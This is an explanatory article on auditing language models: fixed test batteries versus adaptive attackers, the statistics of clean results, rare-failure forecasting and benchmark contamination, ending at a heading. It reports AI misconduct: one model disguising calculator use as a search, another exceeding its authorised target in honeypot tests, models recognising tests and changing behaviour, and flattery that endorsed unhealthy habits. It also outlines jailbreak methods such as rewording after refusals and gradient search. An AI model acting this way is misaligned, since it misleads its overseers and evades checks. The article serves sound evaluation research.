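# Fixed Prompt Batteries and Adaptive Adversaries in Model Auditing

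## What are a fixed prompt battery and an adaptive adversary?

An audit of an AI model systematically assesses it against stated criteria. Auditors of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, mostly work by giving the model inputs and judging its responses. They choose these inputs in two broad ways. A fixed prompt battery is a set of test prompts that the auditor chooses before the audit and does not change in response to the model's answers. An adaptive adversary is a person or program that revises its attempts based on the model's responses or known defences. A campaign is one complete run of an adaptive adversary against a model, however many prompts it takes.

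Suppose two auditors test whether a chatbot will help a user write malicious software. The first sends 500 stored prompts and scores each reply as harmful or harmless. No reply is harmful, so the result is clean, meaning that the behaviour never appeared in the test. The second reads each refusal, guesses what triggered it and rewrites the request, and on the forty-first attempt the chatbot writes the software.

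The first auditor can report that this version of the chatbot gave no harmful help on these 500 prompts under this scoring rule. She can run the same prompts on next month's version and compare. If the prompts are a random sample of what users send, she can also estimate how rare the behaviour is in use. The second auditor can report that at least one input defeats the safeguards, and that one person with a chat window found it in 41 attempts. He can't tell how many ordinary users will run into it. If he had given up after two days, he could have reported only that one tester of his skill found no way through in that time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in a 2025 account of a workshop on AI testing that red-teaming, the field's name for adversarial testing, can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

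### The parts of an audit

The two reports do not conflict, but a reader can tell only because the example describes what each auditor did. An audit has a claim under test, a threat model, a procedure, a scoring rule, a level of access and a budget.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour under specified conditions, as judged by stated criteria. One of their examples is an image classifier that must maintain a minimum accuracy on images with a given severity of random noise. Passing that test is no evidence of how the classifier handles fog or blur. The threat model specifies who might misuse or attack the system, and with what access, knowledge and budget. The procedure covers how the auditor arrives at inputs, including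 any elicitation (techniques for getting a model to show a behaviour or capability it has).

The scoring rule determines which outputs count as failures, and it can matter as much as the prompts. If a chatbot agrees to write malicious software but produces code that does not run, it fails under a rule that counts willingness but passes under one that counts only working programs.

A harm rate therefore depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way the evaluator samples (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. The same is true of the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack gets the targeted behaviour. It means little unless it is reported with a budget and a scoring rule.

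### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients, which indicate how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

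Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning, which is further training on data the auditor chooses, as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify it as grey-box and reserve white-box for auditors who may also write the training objective. Casper and colleagues classify access to output probabilities as grey-box, while Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, classify it as black-box.

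Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complained that authors overloaded the terms "white-box" and "black-box". They instead listed what an attacker might know or have access to: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness in the running system, and whether queries are allowed and what they return. A report that gives such a list is easier to check than one that only uses a label such as "black-box".

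### Four claims that audits run together

In the malicious software example, an auditor might want to know how often the chatbot produces such software in ordinary use, or whether a determined attacker can make it do so. She might also want to know whether the model can write working malicious software at all, regardless of its safeguards, or whether its weights contain a particular text, such as the source code of a well-known computer worm that was in the training data.

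A model's answers, its capabilities and what it has memorized are separate things. A model can refuse every request in a battery and still be able to write the worm. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A model that refuses hasn't performed, but it may still be competent. A model can also write new malicious code without having memorized any. Or the worm's source may be stored in the weights although no tester has yet found a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. Researchers call the storage memorization and the reproduction extraction. A chatbot with a search tool might even print the worm's code without having stored any of it.

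One working program, correctly scored, shows that the model can write it and that someone with the tester's access can obtain it. It provides almost no evidence of how often the model writes such programs in ordinary use. A low frequency in ordinary use does not settle any of the other three claims.

The confusion is common. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring the tendencies of AI systems, criticises existing tests for mixing up what a model tends to do with what it can do, or with its refusal mechanisms. CSET found that people use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, although breaking a safeguard is a different aim from finding out what the model can do without it.

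### An average and a maximum

The difference between ordinary use and attack has a simple mathematical form. Write $h(x)$ for the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it receives input $x$; it is a probability because a chatbot picks its words partly at random. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. The frequency of the behaviour in use is then an average:

$$R_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[h(x)]$$

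Let $S$ be the set of inputs that an attacker can reach under the threat model, where one input may be a whole series of messages. The attacker's concern is the largest value in that set:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \max_{x \in S} h(x)$$

A model's average and maximum compliance rates can differ enormously. If users send ten million different requests equally often, and the model always complies with one and never with the rest, the average is one in ten million and the maximum is 1. A battery of 500 requests drawn at random has a one in 20,000 chance of including that request, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day.

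A fixed battery estimates $R_{\text{use}}$ only when its prompts come from $D$. Many safety batteries consist of requests written to be harmful, so the resulting percentage is an average over that list. It is valid for comparing two models, but it measures neither the frequency in use nor the attacker's best result.

A campaign does not compute the maximum either. It searches $S$, and the worst case it finds is a lower bound on that maximum. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, state that in safety assessments generally, the worst behaviour testers identify gives only a lower bound on the worst possible harm, so most evaluations tend to underestimate it. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025, whose excessive flattery reportedly went undetected in the company's tests and led the model to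 endorse some users' unhealthy behaviour. No attacker was involved, so the case is equally a warning that a test can miss problems in ordinary use when its inputs do not resemble what users send.

The two formulas also explain an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues point out. A tester needs only one successful attack to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. By the same reasoning, they recommend that a tester with several attacks score each input by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the images, each scores 50%, but an attacker who has both succeeds on every image.

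### From fixed to adaptive

Several methods fall between the stored list and the determined expert. The table orders them roughly by how much of the test the auditor tailors to the target.

| Method | What changes in response to the target | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts | Nothing | Black-box |
| Stored attack templates | Nothing; the wording worked on earlier models | Black-box |
| Generic automated search | The input, guided by a score | Black-box, or white-box if the search uses gradients |
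| Search designed against the defence | The input and the search's own objective | As above |
| Human experts | The input, the plan and the tester's idea of why the last attempt failed | Usually black-box |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | White-box or grey-box, depending on the definition |
| Work on internals | The activations, or the tester's reading of them | White-box |

Stored attack templates are wrappers that once got past an earlier model's safeguards. They look aggressive, so they are easy to mistake for adaptive testing, but a developer can train against them like any other fixed list. Automated search adapts in a narrow sense. Nasr and colleagues describe its common structure as a loop in which the program proposes candidate inputs, scores the model's responses, selects the most promising candidates and updates how it generates new ones. GCG, a published attack that uses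 gradients, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). But a search that nobody has adjusted to the defence may be optimising the wrong score. If a filter blocks harmful replies after the model has written them, a search that scores only whether the model complies will keep finding inputs whose replies the filter blocks.

The last two rows, fine-tuning and work on internals, differ in kind from the rest because they widen the tester's access to the model. A tester can do either without adapting, for example by applying the same published fine-tuning recipe to every model. Access and adaptation are therefore separate choices, though white-box access allows some forms of adaptation that a chat window does not.

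Athalye and colleagues hold that artificially capping the attacker's computing power is meaningless, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. That is the right standard for a claim that a safeguard holds. An auditor whose claim is about a casual misuser with a free account has good reason to set a smaller budget, provided she states it.

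### Where the idea comes from

The rule that a tester should know the defence is much older than machine learning. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key stays secret, and an army can replace a key more easily than a whole cipher system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* contrasts this with "security through obscurity", in which a system is safe only while outsiders do not understand it. The principle implies that someone who knows how an AI safeguard works should test it.

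Researchers working on image classifiers learned this again between 2017 and 2020. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees nothing odd but the classifier gives the wrong label. Many groups published defences, tested them against known attacks and reported good results.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested each of ten methods for detecting adversarial images against attackers who did not know of the detector, knew its type, or knew it completely. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images of handwritten digits when the attack ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack algorithm at the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, with about 10% more distortion in the images. Tailored attacks like this defeated all ten methods, although a few methods made the attacker's work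 slightly harder.

A year later Athalye and colleagues explained one way a weak defence can look strong. The standard attacks follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. Some defences, by design or by accident, made the gradient useless, so these attacks stalled even though images the model would misclassify still existed. Seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on this effect, and new attacks defeated six completely and one in part. The designers of one defence had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that averaged over the defence's random choices, and accuracy dropped to zero. The two defences that did not hide the gradient kept the robustness originally reported, which shows that a well-made claim of robustness can survive a tailored attack.

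By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, using only tools already in the literature. The researchers who proposed these defences had often reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence, and an adaptive attack reused unchanged is a fixed test. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure could replace fitting the attack to each defence.

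In image research, the set $S$ typically contained all images within a fixed numerical distance of the original. An attacker on a language model has no such limit and can write anything. Yet Nasr and colleagues found that most evaluations of language-model defences had gone back to stored attack prompts, or to generic searches with small budgets.

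## How much does a clean result prove?

AdvBench, a widely used public battery, contains 520 harmful requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses all of them. The simplest analysis treats the prompts as independent trials, with the same probability $p$ of a harmful reply on each. A safe reply then has probability $1-p$, and a clean result over $n$ trials has probability

$$P(\text{clean}) = (1-p)^n$$

A chatbot that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has about a 59% chance ($0.999^{520}$) of passing a battery of 520 prompts. If it fails on one in 100, the chance is about 0.5%.

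### The rule of three

The same formula shows which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A clean result on 520 prompts puts an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. For $n$ prompts, the limit $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

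James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Twelve years later, some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them to apply $3/n$ whenever a series of more than 30 patients shows no complications.

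AI evaluators report zeros too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the misgrading rate at about one in 930. In the paper's own example, a small model completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords, and it fails if it writes a comparison whose running time could leak information. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures either before or after the model's security training, so they cannot show whether the training helped. Measuring the failure rates by direct counting took a few hundred thousand samples.

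The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. An auditor who multiplied the 0.57% limit by ten million daily requests would predict 57,000 harmful replies a day, even though the test found none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that a deliberately cautious limit may backfire when used in a later prediction or decision. It recommends using all the available information about the rate, including what was known before the test.

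### How far a clean result should move an opinion

An auditor who has to approve or reject a model needs to know how much a clean result should change her mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unsafe model with harm rate $p_u$ and an acceptable one with a lower rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of getting it from the unsafe model divided by the probability of getting it from the acceptable one:

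$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

After a clean result, the odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

Kaur sets $p_s$ at half of $p_u$ because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An auditor who began at even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the same auditor should put the chance at 7%.

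Solving for $n$ gives the number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u - p_s}$$

The table gives the results; its last two columns assume that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance it passes 520 prompts | Prompts that hold its chance of passing below 5% | Prompts that cut the odds tenfold | Prompts that cut the odds a hundredfold |
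|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Fixed batteries of ordinary size are therefore adequate for common harms. But for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, an auditor needs about 30,000 prompts just to stop most unsafe models from passing, and the largest of the eight public suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

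The threshold should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, Kaur's decision rule sets $\tau$ at 0.01, the value in the table's last column.

Kaur also calculates when this kind of testing stops being feasible. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000, or cut them tenfold if the rate is below about 1 in 22,000. Ten times as many trials would lower these limits tenfold. The limits also depend on the scoring rule, because a stricter judge that flags borderline replies counts more failures and can make a harm common enough to measure. Kaur credits the mathematics to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and claims only the consequences for evaluation design as new.

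The table doesn't show how rarely an acceptable model gets a clean result. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% gets through 520 prompts without a failure only 7% of the time. A clean result is strong evidence, but an auditor who requires one will reject most of the acceptable models. She can instead compare two models' failure counts, but this takes far more prompts. Kaur puts the number at about 3,700 per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

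One harmful reply can count in a model's favour. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, the unsafe model should fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe. This reasoning applies only when the audit is estimating a failure rate. If the audit is testing whether an attacker can obtain the output at all, a single reproducible failure shows that they can.

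### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

The calculations so far assume independent prompts. Authors of batteries often write a few dozen templates and vary each one, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse its siblings. The survey statistician Leslie Kish dealt with the same problem in 1965, for surveys that interview people in clusters. His design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For clusters of $m$ items it is approximately

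$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 26 templates with 20 variants each, and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is then 2.9, so the battery is about as informative as 179 independent prompts. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. Under that model, a chatbot with an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes about 75% of the time, compared with 59% if the prompts were independent, and the 95% limit after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If all the variants of a template always behaved alike, the auditor would effectively have only 26 trials, and the limit would be 11%.

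Measured correlations can be larger than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention in their answers, gave the models each prompt 20 times. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error tripled when he accounted for the shared passages, which is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions.

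Repeating a prompt is the extreme case of sharing a template. More samples give a better estimate of how the model handles that prompt, but as Miller notes, they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. For example, 520 replies collected by running ten prompts 52 times each still test the model on only ten prompts.

Kaur found a published result that mixes counts of prompts and replies. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five sampled replies to each. The four cases are prompts, so they support a per-prompt rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual replies, but the card did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

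A clean result also prevents the auditor from calculating $\rho$ from her own data, because scores that are all zero do not vary. She has to take $\rho$ from another test or assume a high value.

### Prompts unlike real traffic

A battery can have enough independent prompts and still give no information about ordinary use. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test prompts and $D$, as before, the distribution of inputs in use. A clean result limits the average of $h(x)$, the probability of harm on input $x$, over $Q$, which may differ greatly from the average over $D$. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help whenever the user writes in Portuguese, and the battery is in English. If nearly all users write in Portuguese, every run of the battery will be clean, yet almost every user can get harmful help.

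To carry a limit from $Q$ to $D$, the auditor needs an assumption that links them. One is that no input is more than $k$ times as likely in use as in the test. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)] \le k\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[h(x)]$$

With $k = 10$, the limit rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. If users send any prompt that the battery could never contain, no finite $k$ exists and the clean result gives no limit.

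Kaur compared two public batteries with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a standard measure of text similarity, the batteries' prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, so a battery of harmful requests could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

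A developer can avoid much of the problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from ChatGPT users who allow such use of their data, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in the new replies with its rate after release. For kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual battery, which consists of real prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it correctly in 7.

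OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its typical forecast of how often a model would misbehave was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but 35.2 occurred. They blame this miss more on differences between their replay system and the live one than on changes in what users asked. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

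Using representative prompts does not make rare failures easier to find. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate this method can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a run of one million.

### Repeated attempts

The formula for a clean result also describes an attacker who keeps trying. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $B$ tries is

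$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^B$$

If each prompt has a probability $p = 0.001$ of making a chatbot fail, the chatbot will pass a battery of 520 prompts 59% of the time. An attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 693 tries. After 10,000 tries, that chance is 99.995%, and the attacker can expect about ten successes.

The formula holds only if nobody blocks the attacker's account, the tries are independent, and the replies have some randomness. A model that always picks the most likely next word gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so repeating the prompt doesn't help the attacker.

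Most chatbots sample their words at random, so their answers to the same request can vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its likeliest answer, it produced harmful text for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. The share for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe once each had answered about 1,000 times.

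An automated judge scored these answers, 10,000 for each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of the requests as broken even if none were. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer such errors, at least on that model's answers, but repeated sampling needs a much more accurate judge than a single pass does.

An attacker who also rewords his request is even more likely to succeed. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each request, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings.

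### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test scored only as pass or fail throws away information. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in 500 samples and one that does so once in a billion will usually both pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in probability to predict failures at a larger scale than they test.

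They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. They convert each one to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, then in the upper tail

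$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst prompt among 100,000, they read off the score at which $S$ equals 1 in 100,000.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the worst prompt's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. In a safety test, it is worse for a forecast to be too low than too high. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

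Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of those cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Their forecasts can therefore correct for a battery's small size, but not for differences between its prompts and those that users or attackers send. The forecast can also be far too low if the test set happens to miss a rare kind of failure, because the line is based on ten prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that small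 tests forecast its worst cases more accurately.

Estimating the elicitation probabilities is itself expensive when they are tiny. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer $y$ by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is harmful}]$$

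This let them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues instead create the unsafe version by reversing the change that safety training made to the model's word probabilities, then pushing further in the same direction. They measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. About 1,000 scored samples were enough to estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000, while a direct count at that rate can take hundreds of thousands of samples.

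Kaur's feasibility limit applies to auditors who can only sample and count. These newer methods get below it, but they require the weights, or at least complete word probabilities, from the model before and after safety training. They also need the unsafe version to fail in the same ways as the original. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a similar extrapolation, pointed out that if the unsafe version favours one insult, the method will track that word and miss the other insults that the original model uses. Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem when a failure could take several forms. Importance sampling sometimes gave badly wrong estimates, and extrapolation did better.

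Auditors without access to a model's weights have fewer options. One is to break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply, Eshra and colleagues find the prompts with the longest replies, search near them for prompts with even longer replies, and multiply the conditional probabilities. They needed as few as 200 queries. However, their prompts are strings of tokens that a mathematical procedure generates with the help of another model, and the estimates changed considerably when they changed that model. They say their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

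Specialised methods can also return false zeros. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and reports that importance sampling over prompts often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets. When the method finds none, it estimates the probability as zero.

### What a failed campaign proves

When an adaptive adversary uses up the budget and finds nothing, that is a clean result too. Kaur applies the same likelihood ratio to it, with the success rates of the procedure in place of the harm rates of the model. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After $n$ independent failed campaigns,

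$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur reports the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

Suppose an adaptive campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model (90%) as with an unsafe one (10%), so one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, or 3.17 bits. If an unsafe model produces harm on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, a fixed battery needs about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

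Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. A failure then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Five such failures give 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the more selective campaign. Both procedures have a 90% success rate against unsafe models, so that rate alone does not show how strongly a failure counts as evidence. Kaur made up these rates for illustration.

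The calculation counts campaigns because the prompts within a campaign depend on one another. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adjusted to the last reply, has run one trial. If she misunderstood the safeguard at the start, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Counting them as 100 trials would multiply the apparent evidence by 100. For a second trial, someone has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt.

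Nobody can know $q_1$ without a positive control, a model known to have the property the campaign is meant to detect. If a campaign has never succeeded against such a model, its failure against a new one may mean only that the campaign is weak. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of $q_1$. If a campaign succeeds against nine of ten controls, the 95% confidence interval for $q_1$ runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. At 56%, with $q_0$ still at 0.1, one failed campaign provides about 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17. The controls also have to be about as hard to break as the model under test. If they comply with the first blunt request, any procedure will have a high $q_1$. The estimate will also be too high if the real target recognises tests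 and changes its behaviour but the controls don't.

The chance of success against an acceptable model, $q_0$, is harder to measure because the auditor needs models that she already knows are acceptable. If she has none, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for $q_0$, which gives a lower limit for the evidence. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is at most 0.5, a failed campaign provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence.

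## Why do fixed batteries lose value once they are known?

The calculations for a clean result assume that the model behaves no more safely on the battery's prompts than on other prompts of the same kind. That assumption is reasonable the first time an auditor uses a battery she wrote in private, but much less so once she has published it or the developer has read it in the server logs. The developer may have trained the model on those prompts or similar ones, or otherwise arranged good answers to them. A model can also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, even if nobody intended it to.

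### Training on the test

AdvBench's 520 requests have been on the public web since 2023, so a developer who collects web text for training will probably collect them too. Suppose a chatbot fails on 4% of new requests of the AdvBench kind, but its training covered three-quarters of the actual battery and it never fails on those. The battery then gives a failure rate of 1%. In general, if training covered a share $c$ of the prompts and made the model safe on them, a true rate $r$ appears as

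$$R_{\text{battery}} = (1-c)\,r$$

Outsiders rarely know $c$, but they can measure the gap by writing new test items of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), from the data company Scale AI, did this for GSM8K, a public set of school math word problems on which developers had reported scores for years. Scale AI commissioned about 1,200 new problems and checked that people found them about as hard as the old ones. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new set, and the drop tended to be larger for models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. Accuracy barely fell for many of the leading models. Because the drop varies between models, an auditor can't correct for publication by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

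Removing exact copies of a test from the training data does not solve the problem. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded or translated test questions. The model matched GPT-4, then the leading model, on the original benchmarks, although a string-matching filter would not have flagged its training data.

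Developers have the same worry about their own tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws had affected such results, so it built a new version covering June to August 2026. The old test also can't measure any improvement beyond a perfect score.

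Training on a safety battery is not always cheating, because a model that has learned to refuse 520 harmful requests is safer on those 520. The auditor wants to know whether it is also safer on harmful requests outside the battery, and to judge that she needs to know how the battery relates to the model's training.

One of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence for Astra's good behaviour is a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The company built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, six days after publishing it. The revision clarified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training, and how its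 "honeypot" test, which tempts the model with a forbidden shortcut, related to training and to the incident. It also stated that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The fall from 48% to zero is good evidence that OpenAI changed the behaviour it measured, but how far the change extends beyond the test depends on how closely the training resembled it.

### Preparing for the inspector

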